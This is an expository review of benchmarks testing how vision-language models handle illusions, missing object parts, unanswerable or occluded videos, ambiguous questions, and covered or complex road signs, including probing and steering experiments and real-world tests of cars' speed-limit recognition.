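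Suppose the top line looks longer in the normal Müller-Lyer drawing. The reversed drawing swaps the arrowheads, so the bottom line looks longer. A model that always answers "top" matches the illusion in only one of the two drawings, which gives a D of 0.5. A model that switches from "top" to "bottom" when the arrowheads are swapped has a D close to 1.

Other questions, such as whether a triangle is present, required a yes or no answer. For these, Watanabe subtracted the share of illusory answers on the control images from the share on the illusions, which cancels out answers that depend only on recognising the general figure. He counted an effect as driven by the picture if it was statistically clear on the measure used for that question.

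| Model | Illusory answers to the physical question | Illusory answers after hearing the truth | D after hearing the truth | Illusions with an effect driven by the picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 without thinking | 13% | 71% | 0.55 | 6 of 25 |
| Haiku 5.5 with thinking | 3% | 81% | 0.77 | 14 of 25 |
| Sonnet 5.5 without thinking | 0.4% | 89% | 0.81 | 13 of 25 |
| Sonnet 5.5 with thinking | 0.6% | 87% | 0.85 | 16 of 25 |

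Haiku without thinking gave many illusory answers, but they hardly depended on the arrowheads and other features that cause the illusions. Sonnet's answers usually did. On the Müller-Lyer and Ebbinghaus figures, its D was 1.00 both before and after it was told the truth. The picture could also outweigh a statement in the question. When Watanabe told the models that the side opposite the one favoured by the illusion was larger, 81% to 87% of the answers that named a side still followed the illusion. On control images, which favoured neither side, Sonnet accepted the false statement about 84% of the time.

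For five figures, however, the models also reported the effect in the controls. One is the Kanizsa triangle, in which three black discs with wedges cut out seem to form the corners of a white triangle. In the control, the wedges face outwards and people see no triangle, but the models reported one in 90% to 100% of cases. They also called the Fraser spiral a spiral when the twist that causes the illusion was missing, and reported movement or shimmering in the controls for the Pinna–Brelstaff rings and the Ouchi pattern. These answers must have come from recognising the figures.

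For the fifth figure, the rotating snakes, both models reported rotation in the control, but Sonnet with thinking also named the correct direction of the illusory rotation in the other drawings, with a D of 0.99. Haiku chose the same direction regardless of the drawing. Sonnet may therefore have reported movement because it recognized the figure, and determined the direction from details of the picture.

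A high D shows that an answer depends on the picture, but not that the model perceives the lines as unequal. The model could detect which line has arrowheads pointing inwards and apply a rule learned from text that such lines look longer. Watanabe says he cannot tell from his data whether the answers come from a human-like illusion or from learned descriptions of one. He tested no people, and both models come from one company.

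Watanabe's results do not contradict those of Sun and colleagues. In all of his illusion drawings of lines, circles and greys, the two things being compared were physically the same. A model that recognises the figure and recites "they are actually the same" would answer the physical question correctly every time. The same approach would fail on the inverted images in VI-Probe. Watanabe included real differences of 10% only in the controls, where Sonnet detected them in at least 99% of cases. It is therefore still unknown whether these newer models notice a real difference inside a famous illusion.

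### MissingBench-Verified

Missing parts are especially hard for models. In *CounterCount*, models still gave the normal number in 64% to 67% of cases when a part had been removed, compared with 22% to 36% when one had been added. Unlike an extra ear, a missing one leaves nothing to notice but ordinary fur or background.

Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this with real photographs in *MissingBench-Verified*. They took 452 pictures of everyday objects and removed one essential part from each, such as a bicycle's handlebar or a kettle's spout. They used an AI image editor for 64% of them and a manual eraser for the rest. The unedited photographs were matched controls. For every picture, the question was whether the named part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible.

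Nine models released in 2026 answered the questions in October. All of them did well on the original images, so they could recognize the parts when the images included them.

| Viewer | Originals correct | Missing part noticed | Noticed, with report before the question | Noticed, with report after the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.1% | 70.1% | 74.8% | 76.3% |
| Qwen3.8 Omni Flash | 96.5% | 60.4% | 63.5% | 76.3% |
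| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98.5% | 54.2% | 55.3% | 61.5% |
| Grok 4.7 | 94.2% | 50.0% | 60.6% | 63.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.8% | 46.9% | 52.4% | 62.6% |
| GLM 5.3 FlashX | 97.8% | 46.2% | 56.9% | 61.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 96.5% | 45.1% | 55.5% | 75.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 99.1% | 42.7% | 52.9% | 59.7% |
| MiMo v2.6 Pro | 96.2% | 39.6% | 47.1% | 57.7% |
| Three annotators | 100.0% | 97.6% | – | – |

When the models were wrong, they more often described the missing part as clearly visible than as hard to see. All nine models failed on the same 73 edited pictures, and all nine succeeded on another 72.

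The annotators' score is somewhat inflated. Luo and colleagues kept an edited picture only if at least two of the three annotators said the part was not visible, then used the same annotators' answers as the human baseline. But only 21 pictures needed re-editing, and the team dropped 12 from an earlier set of 464, so this selection can't explain a gap of 27 points or more. The annotators also knew that some pictures had been edited and rated each one for signs of editing, while the models had no such warning. In *CounterCount*, a similar warning raised models' accuracy by only about four points.

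Naming the part in the question might have suggested that it was there. To check this, the researchers asked five of the models to list every visible part. The models left the missing part out of 51% to 80% of the lists, but they also left out 10% to 14% of the parts that were present. After correcting for these omissions, the researchers found that the models had detected 40% to 67% of the missing parts. These rates were similar to the models' scores on the direct question and ranked the models in the same order, so the errors did not depend on naming the part.

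Luo and colleagues then gave the models a simulated object detector report in which the part was not found and the confidence that it was present was only 0.03. The report helped more when it came after the model's first answer, with a request to reconsider, than when it came before the question. Even then, 44% to 85% of the initial errors remained, depending on the model. The request to reconsider may account for some of the improvement. The researchers gave the report only with edited pictures, where it was true, so the experiment can't show whether the models re-examined the picture or simply relied on the report. Giving a false report with an unedited picture would help distinguish the two.

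Real detectors were of little use. The researchers tested three that search a picture for any object named in words. When a random original was compared with a random edited picture, the best detector gave the original a higher confidence score 64% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. It still reported the missing part in 74% of the edited pictures. These detectors do not compose answers as a vision-language model does, so matching a name to a picture can be unreliable even without that step.

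Luo and colleagues tested whether a model holds information that it leaves out of its answer. They used Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model that noticed only 29.4% of the missing parts, and trained linear probes on its internal activity to tell edited pictures from originals. From the second layer of the language model onwards, the probes scored a random edited picture as more likely to be edited than a random original 89% to 94% of the time. When the model had to answer without reasoning first, the probability it gave to "not visible" was higher for the edited picture in 82% of such pairs.

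The probe may have detected traces of editing rather than the absence itself, so this result doesn't establish that the model encoded the absence and then left it out of its answer. The probe's score was already 87% at the first layer. The researchers also trained probes on the image tokens for one small area of each picture. These scored 73% both where the part had been and far from it. If they had been detecting the absence itself, they should have scored much higher where the part had been.

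Luo and colleagues made the model report more missing parts by shifting its internal activity towards the pattern typical of edited pictures. On a held-out set, the share of missing parts it reported rose from 28% to 65%, but false reports of absence on the original pictures also rose, from 3% to 22%. Its average accuracy across edited and original pictures rose from 63% to 72%, so the change was partly a real improvement and partly a greater tendency to answer "not visible". Rewording the question and telling the model that it was "a careful visual inspector" had a similar but smaller effect.

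### How to tell recall from perception

A model can answer correctly about a familiar picture through either recall or perception. Researchers can tell the two apart only by using a picture that contradicts what the model has learned, so that recall and perception lead to different answers. If the model gives the familiar answer to that picture but gets the matched control right, the error suggests recall. If the model also struggles with the control, as models often did in VI-Probe, the cause may be poor vision or a preference for one answer.

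A stronger test of illusions would combine the two designs. It would put real differences of various sizes inside the famous figures, as Sun and colleagues did, and use reversals like Watanabe's so that the differences sometimes agree with the illusion and sometimes oppose it. A model that repeats the memorized textbook answer would answer "same" every time. One that compares the lines accurately would identify the longer line. A model susceptible to the illusion as people are would make most of its errors when a small real difference opposed the illusion, and the size of difference needed for it to answer correctly would measure the illusion's strength.

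Tests with missing parts need a different control, because removing a part also leaves traces of editing in the picture. Researchers could use the same editor to repaint a bicycle's handlebar without removing it, then train a probe to tell these pictures from ones in which the handlebar is gone. Both sets would contain traces of editing, so a probe that separated them would be much better evidence that the model had detected the absence.

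## Recognising that the image does not settle the question

If leaves hide both digits of a speed-limit sign, no system can read the number, and the useful answer is that the photograph does not show it. Giving this kind of answer is called abstention. A system can make two errors here: stating a number that the image does not support, or declining to read a sign that is legible enough. Reducing either error tends to increase the other. For example, a model that never answers will never misread a sign, but it will also fail to read the legible signs that a driver needs.

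### How scoring encourages guessing

Suppose a test awards one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model that gives 30 a 40% chance of being the number behind the leaves can expect 0.4 points from answering "30" and none from abstaining, so it should guess. It should guess even if the chance is 5%. A penalty of k points for each wrong answer changes this. If p is the probability of being right, then:

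expected score = p − k × (1 − p)

This is above zero only when p is greater than k / (1 + k), so the penalty sets a confidence threshold. The table applies the rule to three signs, with invented probabilities.

| Sign | Probability that the best answer is right | Expected score, no penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncovered | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| First digit half covered | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
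| Both digits covered | 0.40 | 0.40 | −0.20 | −5.00 |
| *Threshold for answering* | | *0* | *0.50* | *0.90* |

With no penalty, the model should answer all three. With a penalty of 9, which might suit a car, it should read only the uncovered sign. The rule fails if the model's probabilities are wrong, since a model that assigns a probability of 0.95 to a guess will answer under any of these penalties. Most of the benchmarks described so far count only correct answers, so a model does best on them by always guessing when it is unsure.

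### TRAPSBench

Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026), in *TRAPSBench*, measured both errors with 1,404 pairs of items made in a physics simulator. Each pair has a control, which contains everything needed to answer, and a counterpart that nobody could answer from the evidence given. They made the counterparts in three ways:

- **Occlusion (202 pairs).** An opaque wall hides the decisive event, such as a collision or the end of a ball's path.
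- **Chaos (500 pairs).** The video stops before tumbling dice or a ball dropping through pegs has settled, when tiny differences in motion still decide the result. The control runs to the end.
- **Impossible questions (702 pairs).** The video is the control, unchanged, but the question has no answer in it, such as "What is the weight of the red color?"

The models answered in their own words. Three language models then judged from the text alone whether each reply abstained and whether it matched the simulator's result. A reply that expressed doubt but still chose an answer counted as an answer. The combined score is:

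score = accuracy × max(0, justified abstentions − needless abstentions)

Accuracy is the share of controls the model answered correctly. Justified abstentions are the share of unanswerable items on which it abstained, and needless abstentions are the share of controls on which it abstained. On the occlusion pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash had rates of 73.9%, 44.1% and 2.6%, which gives a score of 0.739 × (0.441 − 0.026), or about 0.31. A model that always answers or always abstains scores zero.

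The standard instructions did not mention abstention. A second version told the models to reply "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient. The table shows nine of the 16 models. The first two columns of results cover the whole benchmark, and the others cover only the occlusion pairs.

| Model | Score, standard | Score, told to abstain | Justified abstentions, standard | Justified abstentions, told to abstain | Needless abstentions, told to abstain |
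|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.292 | 0.467 | 44% | 76% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.224 | 0.448 | 36% | 82% | 7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.199 | 0.564 | 19% | 84% | 7% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.160 | 0.215 | 12% | 58% | 36% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.142 | 0.155 | 11% | 11% | 3% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 0.126 | 0.447 | 11% | 83% | 3% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 0.079 | 0.101 | 22% | 34% | 20% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.064 | 0.400 | 1% | 74% | 2% |
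| GPT-5 Mini | 0.018 | 0.224 | 0% | 45% | 1% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest standard score of the 16 models. The best models answered about 72% of the controls correctly, so even perfect abstention could not have raised their scores much above 0.72. The researchers report no human scores, and the models they tested predate GPT-6 and Gemini 4.

Reasoning before answering had mixed effects on how often models abstained. Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained on 44% of the occluded clips with reasoning and 14% without it, but the reasoning version of the large Qwen3-VL model abstained on 10% and the non-reasoning version on 14%.

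The models were better at abstaining when the occluder was obvious. In the first version of the benchmark, they abstained on 27% of clips in three scenarios where something plainly hid the event, such as a race through a tunnel, and on 5% in the other twelve. These figures are approximate, because the team later discarded 24 of that version's 226 occlusion pairs and corrected 22. They fit the results from O-Bench, where models tended to answer that nothing covered an object, since a model that overlooks the occluder has little reason to abstain.

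When the models answered but should have abstained, they rarely presented the answer as a guess. Pramono and colleagues classified about 100 such replies from each of six models, and 87% to 99% contained an observation that the video did not support. In one reply, Gemini 2.5 Pro described an object that entered at one second, hit a wall at 3.2 seconds and rebounded, although none of this was visible.

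### Evidence that models encode what is missing

Pramono and colleagues argue that the models encode the lack of evidence but fail to express it. Their simplest evidence is that the instruction to abstain raised GPT-5's justified abstentions on occluded clips from 1% to 74% and hardly changed its accuracy on the controls, so the model could evidently tell many of the unanswerable clips from the others. The standard instructions may partly explain why it rarely abstained without that instruction, though they would not explain the invented observations. They told the models that their output would guide a robot in real time and asked for a final answer, which a model could take as a request for its best guess.

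The researchers also trained linear probes on the internal activity of Qwen3-VL-8B to separate unanswerable items from controls. Within one set, the probes separated them perfectly from the first layer, but they could have done so by detecting the wall, so the researchers also trained probes on one set and applied them to another. A probe trained on the videos that stopped early gave a random occluded clip a higher score than a random control 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the other direction, the figure was 76%. Results were similar when the researchers used only items where the model had failed to abstain.

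The figures ranged from 57% to 91%. The highest came from training on occluded videos and testing on impossible questions about chaotic scenes. A wall in the picture and an impossible question have little in common except that both make an item unanswerable, so this result is hard to attribute to a visual cue. However, the researchers chose the best of 37 layers for each pairing after seeing the test results. Unanswerable items and controls differ consistently within each set, so even an unrelated pattern might separate them well at some layer.

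Changing the activity directly gave stronger evidence. The researchers found a direction by subtracting the model's average activity on controls from its average on unanswerable items. They then shifted the activity along this direction while the model answered questions from other sets under the instruction to abstain. This raised abstentions on controls from 11% to 54%. Shifting the activity the opposite way on unanswerable items reduced abstentions from 67% to 32%.

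Not every shift of that size has this effect. On the occlusion controls, abstentions rose to 46% with the direction from occluded clips but reached only 2% with the direction from chaotic clips. The researchers acknowledge that the occlusion direction could represent hedging in general rather than missing evidence.

The claim that the difficulty lies in expression is less well supported. Under the standard instructions, the shift raised Qwen3-VL-8B's abstentions on controls only from 0% to 1%, which Pramono and colleagues interpret as a block on the output. But LLaVA showed no such block, and Gemma showed only a partial one. On the corrected occlusion clips, telling Qwen3-VL-8B, the model whose internal signal they studied most closely, to abstain did not increase its justified abstentions.

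### Occluded videos that still contain the answer

In *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*, Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026) hid parts of videos but kept the questions answerable. (Their benchmark, REVEAL, is unrelated to the video-completion method of the same name.) They replaced each frame with four copies, each showing only 24 of its 128 vertical strips, about 19% of the picture, on a black background. The visible strips changed from copy to copy, so every part of the scene appeared within a short time. The original answer therefore remained correct, and choosing "Cannot determine from the video" was an error.

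People and models answered the same multiple-choice questions about the original and occluded clips. The table covers 196 questions about time, such as the order of events. "Correct answers kept" is the share of a person's or model's correct answers on the original clips that stayed correct on the occluded ones.

| Viewer | Original clips | Occluded clips | Correct answers kept | Occluded clips, no option to abstain |
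|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95% | 92% | 97% | – |
| GPT-5-nano | 57% | 19% | 35% | 31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74% | 8% | 11% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 45% | 6% | 11% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 54% | 6% | 8% | 6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 43% | 3% | 1% | 2% |

On 183 questions about spatial matters, people kept 92% of their correct answers and the best model, GPT-5-nano, kept 45%.

Some details of the human baseline are uncertain. Five students took the test, which the paper describes as 25 items in one place and as the full sets in another. They saw each original clip before its occluded version, so memory may have helped them, although the researchers left an interval between the two. These problems could not plausibly explain a gap of more than 60 points.

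Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on the occluded clips was 40% when it had to choose an answer and 8% when it could abstain, so it presumably abstained often. Those abstentions were needless under the test's rules, but a model that would be right only 40% of the time should decline if a wrong answer loses it even one point. Its main failure was in combining the strips, and declining was a sensible response. The three open models scored between 2% and 6% even without the option to abstain, which is less than random guessing would normally give. Some of their errors may therefore have come from unusable replies or a preference for certain options.

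The models could also take in only a limited number of frames, and the masking quadrupled the number. To check whether this explained the failures, Sethuraman and colleagues cut still pictures into quarters and showed the quarters either one after another or together in a grid. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40% with the sequence and 76% with the grid, and Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 6% and 54%. People scored 84% and 96%. Four frames are well within any model's limit, so the models did have difficulty combining evidence over time.

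Another part of the benchmark used black videos, for which abstention was the correct answer. The questions concerned cooking steps, whose usual order suggests an answer. People abstained every time, GPT-5-nano did so 57% of the time, and the other five models did so between 9% and 18% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rate, although it seems to have declined many questions when the video did show the answer.

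### Clear images and unclear questions

Sometimes the image is clear but the question is ambiguous. If a blind person photographs a kitchen counter with window cleaner and dish soap on it and asks "What is the cleaning product?", the system may name the window cleaner. Either reading of the duck-rabbit is correct, but a person asking this question usually means one particular object, and an accurate answer about the other could lead them to wash plates with window cleaner.

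Chen, Tseng and colleagues call this focus ambiguity in *Acknowledging Focus Ambiguity in Visual Questions*. Their 2025 dataset has 5,500 questions about images and marks every region that each question could refer to. About 44% of the questions are ambiguous, with a median of three possible regions. In a sample of 265 ambiguous questions, 61.5% were ambiguous because the image contained several things of the same kind, such as two mirrors. Another 31% were vague questions, such as "What is this?", about images containing different kinds of things.

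The researchers asked four models, now dated, whether each question was ambiguous. GPT-4o did best, answering 69.6% correctly when told to think step by step. A model that called every question unambiguous would have scored about 56%. Some models mostly gave one answer. When given no examples and not asked to reason, Molmo-7B called 99.5% of the questions ambiguous, while InternVL2 called 28.5% of them ambiguous.

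A model that recognises an ambiguity still has to choose how to respond. In *AQuA*, Jang and Kim (2026) distinguish four situations, each with its own best response. They tested models on 3,600 questions about everyday photographs and graded the type of response separately from its factual accuracy. GPT-5's replies were faithful to the image 98% of the time, but it rarely chose the right type of response when the question was ambiguous. The table shows how often the models chose the right type, regardless of accuracy. The last column comes from a separate check in which three people chose a response for each of 200 questions.

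| Situation | Best response | GPT-5 | GPT-5, told the options | Qwen2.5-VL-3B after training | Majority of people agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question names a clear target | Answer | 90% | 95% | 100% | 50 of 50 |
| The question says "this", and the target is obvious | Infer the target and answer | 1% | 59% | 77% | 48 of 50 |
| Two or three possible targets | List the alternatives | 0% | 11% | 82% | 32 of 50 |
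| Many possible targets | Ask which one | 1% | 5% | 86% | 32 of 50 |

GPT-5 usually gave a single answer, whatever the situation. Its 1% in the second row probably exaggerates the problem, because the grading seems to have treated a direct answer as the wrong type unless it explained what "this" referred to. The last two rows show the problem more clearly. GPT-5 almost always picked an object and described it, when a person might have asked "Which one?"

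The people in the check often disagreed with the dataset's labels on whether to list or to ask, particularly when there were three or four possible targets. The trained model matched those labels more often than the majority of people did, so it had partly learned this dataset's particular cutoff between listing and asking.

### How well the remedies work

Telling a model that it may abstain is easy and often effective. In TRAPSBench it raised the scores of all 16 models, and most of them abstained needlessly less than 10% of the time, but Gemma declined 36% of the answerable occlusion clips. Even a low rate of needless abstention can matter when most images are clear. If one road sign in 100 were unreadable, a model with Gemini 3.1 Pro's rates on the occlusion clips would decline nearly eight readable signs for every unreadable one it declined. That might be acceptable in a car that can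 slow down and take another image, but it would soon annoy someone using a phone to read labels.

Instructions work less well when the model has to choose among several responses. In AQuA, Qwen2.5-VL-72B asked for clarification in 46% of the cases that called for it after being told about the options, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 30%. GPT-5 hardly improved.

Training had a much larger effect there. Jang and Kim first showed two small models examples of each type of response, then gave them 1 point for choosing the right type, 0.7 if that response contained a factual error, and 0 for choosing the wrong type. Asking a question could therefore earn as many points as answering one. The trained Qwen model did about as well on photographs from another collection. In a further test, it correctly answered 80 of 100 questions that called for clarification after receiving a hint about which object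 was meant.

This training used unclear questions, so it does not show that a model would learn to recognise missing visual evidence. Pramono and colleagues leave training on unanswerable videos to future work. Such training would need to include harmless occluders, such as a wall beside the ball's path. Otherwise, a model could learn to abstain whenever it detects a wall.

Reading a model's internal activity could in principle reveal when an image does not settle the question, without changing the model's answers, but so far this method is unreliable. A simple classifier that compared each item's activity with the averages for answerable and unanswerable items caught 89% of the cases in which a wall hid the event, but only 34% of those with a tunnel exit and 7% of those with tumbling dice. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which ordinary users of closed models do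 not have.

Shifting the activity is further from practical use. In the experiments, the researchers knew which items were unanswerable and deliberately pushed the model towards the wrong behaviour on both answerable and unanswerable items. To push it towards the right behaviour, a system would first have to tell the two kinds apart.

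## Road signs that are covered, damaged or altered

Each road sign has one legal meaning, but hiding a small part of the sign can change what it appears to mean. A dog half hidden behind a sofa is still recognisable, but a half-hidden digit can leave a speed limit in doubt, and a missing arrowhead on a lane sign can send a driver into the wrong lane. Even reading a sign correctly may not be enough, because it may apply only to one lane, only to lorries, or only during school hours.

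### Detecting a sign, classifying it and knowing what it requires

Detection means finding a sign in the image, and classification means identifying it, for example as a speed limit of 30. The system must then work out what the sign requires of the vehicle in its current situation. Euro NCAP (2024), which rates the safety of new vehicles in Europe, defines the speed limit in a test protocol for lorries as the legal maximum for a particular vehicle at a given place and time and in given circumstances.

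AI vision systems have few problems with clear signs. *Evaluating Small Vision-Language Models on Distance-Dependent Traffic Perception* (2025) reports that, in a rough comparison, many small models recognised signs in computer-generated street scenes about as well as people did. The Qwen models were almost as accurate at 30 metres as close up. A car at 50 km/h covers 30 metres in about two seconds.

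Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* that models trained on signs from one region often do worse in another, where signs differ in appearance, language and design standards. They combined existing collections and other web images into a dataset of more than a million pictures of 454 kinds of sign.

A system can also recognise a sign and still give the driver the wrong limit. In July 2026 Johanna.be, a Belgian group that campaigns for pedestrians and cyclists, drove about 400 km with Tesla's FSD, which does most of the driving under a driver's supervision. According to Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026), the car's screen showed that it had recognised 30 km/h signs, yet the displayed limit was often 50 km/h. The car exceeded the limit on most of the 30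 km/h stretches around Brussels, averaging 44 km/h. The article gives no cause, but an outdated map could have overridden the camera, or the system could have ended the 30 km/h zones too early. Tesla has published a study concluding that its cars do not speed excessively, but that would not explain why the screen showed the wrong limit.

Systems can also apply a speed limit at the wrong time or on the wrong road. Zheng (2026), in *We took a self-driving car on the road for 100 days*, describes daily tests of a Tesla with FSD in Queensland. The team had to intervene more than 90% of the time at time-restricted limits, such as those in school zones. The car once obeyed a school-zone limit in the evening. In *‘Dangerous’, ‘annoying’ and ‘absolutely hopeless’*, an article from the British consumer organisation Which?, a driver reports that their car suddenly braked from 110 km/h to 40 on a motorway,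 apparently because it had detected a limit on a side road. A system could make all of these mistakes while reading every sign correctly, so tests on cropped pictures of signs would not reveal them.

### Thirty UK signs at seven levels of visibility

Noe, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy: A Dual-Judge Evaluation Protocol*, tested how well a vision-language model could state the meaning of 30 UK signs as less of each remained visible. They used seven levels of visibility, from 100% down to 10%, with an opaque rectangle either extending up from the bottom of the picture or placed at a random position. This gave 390 pictures, including the uncovered originals. Four systems answered three times about each picture, for a total of 4,680 evaluations.

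All four systems ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and differed only in how they used it. One answered directly and two reasoned in steps. The fourth divided the work into three parts, with one examining visual features, another examining text and symbols, and a third combining their findings. Free-form reasoning raised the average score from 4.9 to 5.3 out of 10, while dividing the work lowered it to 3.4.

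Covering signs from the bottom up lowered scores more gradually than covering them with a random block. The text and symbols that distinguish one sign from another tend to be in the upper part, which is covered last. On a no-stopping sign, the hours "8–20" remained visible until only about 30% of the picture was left.

A random block can hide such details much sooner. If the block has the same proportions as the picture and lies wholly inside it, it hides the centre wherever it lands once it covers more than a quarter of the picture, because its sides are then more than half as long as the picture's. The rising rectangle doesn't reach the centre until it covers half. This fits the results, in which the random block did its damage faster between full and half visibility. Covering from the bottom would lose its advantage if the sign's decisive text were at the bottom, and an overhanging branch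 hides the top first.

The researchers also used GPT-4o to grade the answers in two separate ways against short descriptions that two team members had written. In one, it scored each answer's quality from 0 to 10, and in the other, it judged only whether the answer meant the same as the description.

| Visible share of the picture | Answers scoring above 7 | Share of all answers at that level | High-scoring answers that failed the strict check |
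|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 217 | 60% | 21.7% |
| 80% | 319 | 44% | 32.0% |
| 70% | 283 | 39% | 27.6% |
| 50% | 205 | 28% | 27.3% |
| 30% | 54 | 8% | 63.0% |
| 20% | 66 | 9% | 54.5% |
| 10% | 37 | 5% | 54.1% |

As less of the sign was visible, fewer answers scored high, and a larger share of those that did failed the strict check. At 30% visibility or less, that share was between 54% and 63%. One possible reason is that models give vaguer answers when they see little of the sign. A lenient grader may accept a general warning to take care even though it leaves out what the driver must do.

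The strict grader probably rejected too many answers. The lead researcher marked 49 answers without seeing the automatic grades, accepted 17 that the strict grader had rejected, and rejected none that it had accepted. In one example, the reference description was that drivers should slow down enough to stop immediately, and the model answered that they should reduce speed and proceed with caution. Most people would accept that answer, although it leaves out being able to stop immediately.

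Strictness about wording would not by itself explain why the failure rate roughly doubled when most of the sign was hidden. But the size of the increase is uncertain, because the three lowest levels produced only 157 high-scoring answers, and up to 12 of them could concern the same picture. Even at full visibility, only 170 of 360 answers (47%) scored above 7 and passed the strict check, so covering was not the only difficulty.

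The researchers did not test human drivers, so the study cannot show how much of the decline was unavoidable. Covered signs evidently trouble people too. In *Bush it to the limit!*, Hyde (2026) reports that one in five drivers blame a speeding fine on hedges, though some may be using the hedges as an excuse.

### Signs that combine several rules

Many signs contain more than one rule, each with its own lane, hours or type of vehicle. Wang, Lin and Zhao (2026), in *SignReasoner*, tested vision-language models on 195 complex Chinese signs. In their example, a sign bans all trucks from a road between 6:00 and 22:00 but only trucks of 1.5 tonnes or more overnight. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, copied both periods and the weight correctly but merged them into one rule. A driver relying on that rule might take a one-tonne truck down the road at noon, which the sign forbids. Models also miscounted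 arrows and assigned a ban on U-turns to the wrong lane.

The models described each sign in words, and people marked a description correct only if every element was right. The models also filled in a structured form with separate entries for each lane, direction, notice or construction warning, and software checked the entries.

| Model | Description, before training | Description, after training | Form, before training | Form, after training |
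|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-78B | 68.0% | – | 63.6% | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 65.1% | – | 52.3% | – |
| Pangu-MM-7B | 54.1% | 80.0% | 43.0% | 84.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.3% | 73.2% | 38.0% | 84.1% |

After training, the two small models beat untrained models about ten times their size. Wang and colleagues trained them to write a description and then fill in the form for 726 signs, and repeatedly replaced the descriptions with better ones from the improved model. A final stage rewarded the models for forms that needed fewer corrections, but added at most about one percentage point. Training on 5,000 descriptions without the forms helped less, raising the two models' description scores to 70.9% and 58.1%, so separating the rules seems to have mattered more than the number of examples.

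The form also lets a model withhold one detail while reporting the others. It includes a question about whether anything obstructs the sign, and in one example response the model named the road for a right turn but entered "Obstruction" as the destination. Such an answer reports what is legible without inventing the rest, although the main results do not show how reliably the models produce one. The test also used only Chinese signs, cropped from their surroundings, so the models did not have to match a rule to the lane in front of the car.

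### Degraded street scenes

Whole street scenes can test what a system would do as well as what it can read. In *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation*, Cheng and Li (2026) altered photographs from Cityscapes, a standard collection of urban scenes. They blurred the photographs, darkened them or covered part of them with an opaque rectangle, each at three strengths. The largest rectangle covered about a quarter of the picture. They asked three older models, CLIP, SigLIP and Qwen2-VL, what the scene contained and whether it was safe to proceed.

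In the darkest pictures, CLIP's rate of wrong safety answers rose from 58% to 78%, but it fell to 36% under the strongest blur and to 32% when the largest rectangle covered part of the image. Cheng and Li interpret the falls as a sign of unstable reasoning rather than robustness. The rate could also have fallen because CLIP answered "unsafe" more often, if most of the scenes were unsafe.

The models also failed on clean pictures. CLIP left out at least one important object, such as a pedestrian or a traffic sign, in 94% of the clean scenes. Qwen2-VL's safety answers were graded wrong 98% to 100% of the time in every condition, mostly because unclear replies counted as wrong. Only 4% of its replies about clean pictures contained a usable yes or no. The study is therefore weak evidence that poor visibility makes such decisions worse in general.

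The study gives clearer evidence about locating signs, because the researchers also tested programs that label every pixel of a scene. If the published results list categories in the usual Cityscapes order, the overlap between the pixels one program labeled as traffic signs and the actual sign pixels fell from 74% in clean pictures to 14% in the darkest, while the overlap for roads fell only from 98% to 82%. An average over the whole picture can therefore look acceptable even when the program can barely locate the signs.

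In a separate example, a GPT model judged a scene with people crossing in front of the car. It advised against proceeding in every version except the most heavily covered one, where it answered "uncertain" because the rectangle hid much of the view. Cheng and Li count this as an unreliable decision. Some of the people crossing were still visible, so the picture supported a plain "no", although a cautious car could treat "uncertain" as a reason to wait.

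### Speed-limit recognition on real roads

Intelligent speed assistance uses a camera, satellite navigation, map data or a combination of these to display the current speed limit and warn a driver who exceeds it. It has been compulsory in new cars in the European Union since July 2024. The Department for Transport told Which? that the rule would apply in Northern Ireland but not in England, Scotland or Wales, although some reports describe it as compulsory throughout the UK.

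Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, tested the feature in three cars and published its findings in June 2026. Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* gives the results for the best and worst of the three.

| Car | Correct limit, share of distance | Correct limit, share of changes |
|---|---|---|
| BMW i5 | 98.4% | 90.3% |
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |

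The EU requires cars to identify the correct speed limit over at least 90% of the distance in a test of about 250 miles, so both cars met that threshold. Measuring by distance gives most of the weight to long roads where the limit stays the same. For example, a car that was right for 91 miles of motorway and wrong at every change of limit in nine miles of villages would score 91%. Thatcham's measure counts each change once, which better reflects how often a driver receives wrong information.

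All three cars sometimes displayed limits that do not exist in UK law, including 5, 10, 15 and 100 mph. In *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* (Awan, 2026), the Thatcham engineer Yousif Al-Ani recommends filtering out readings that are not valid in the country concerned. In terms of Bayes' rule, this sets the prior probability of those limits to zero. It would stop a car from displaying 100 mph but would not catch a 30 misread as a 50.

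Three cars are a small sample, though Thatcham estimates that their systems represent 10% of those in new cars. The scores measure the complete system, so they do not separate camera errors from map errors or show how often something covered the sign. Menon (2026) points out in *Here's How Cars Recognize Traffic Signs (And Why It Doesn't Always Work)* that a covered sensor, like a covered sign, can cause failures.

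### What maps, repeated frames and other sensors add

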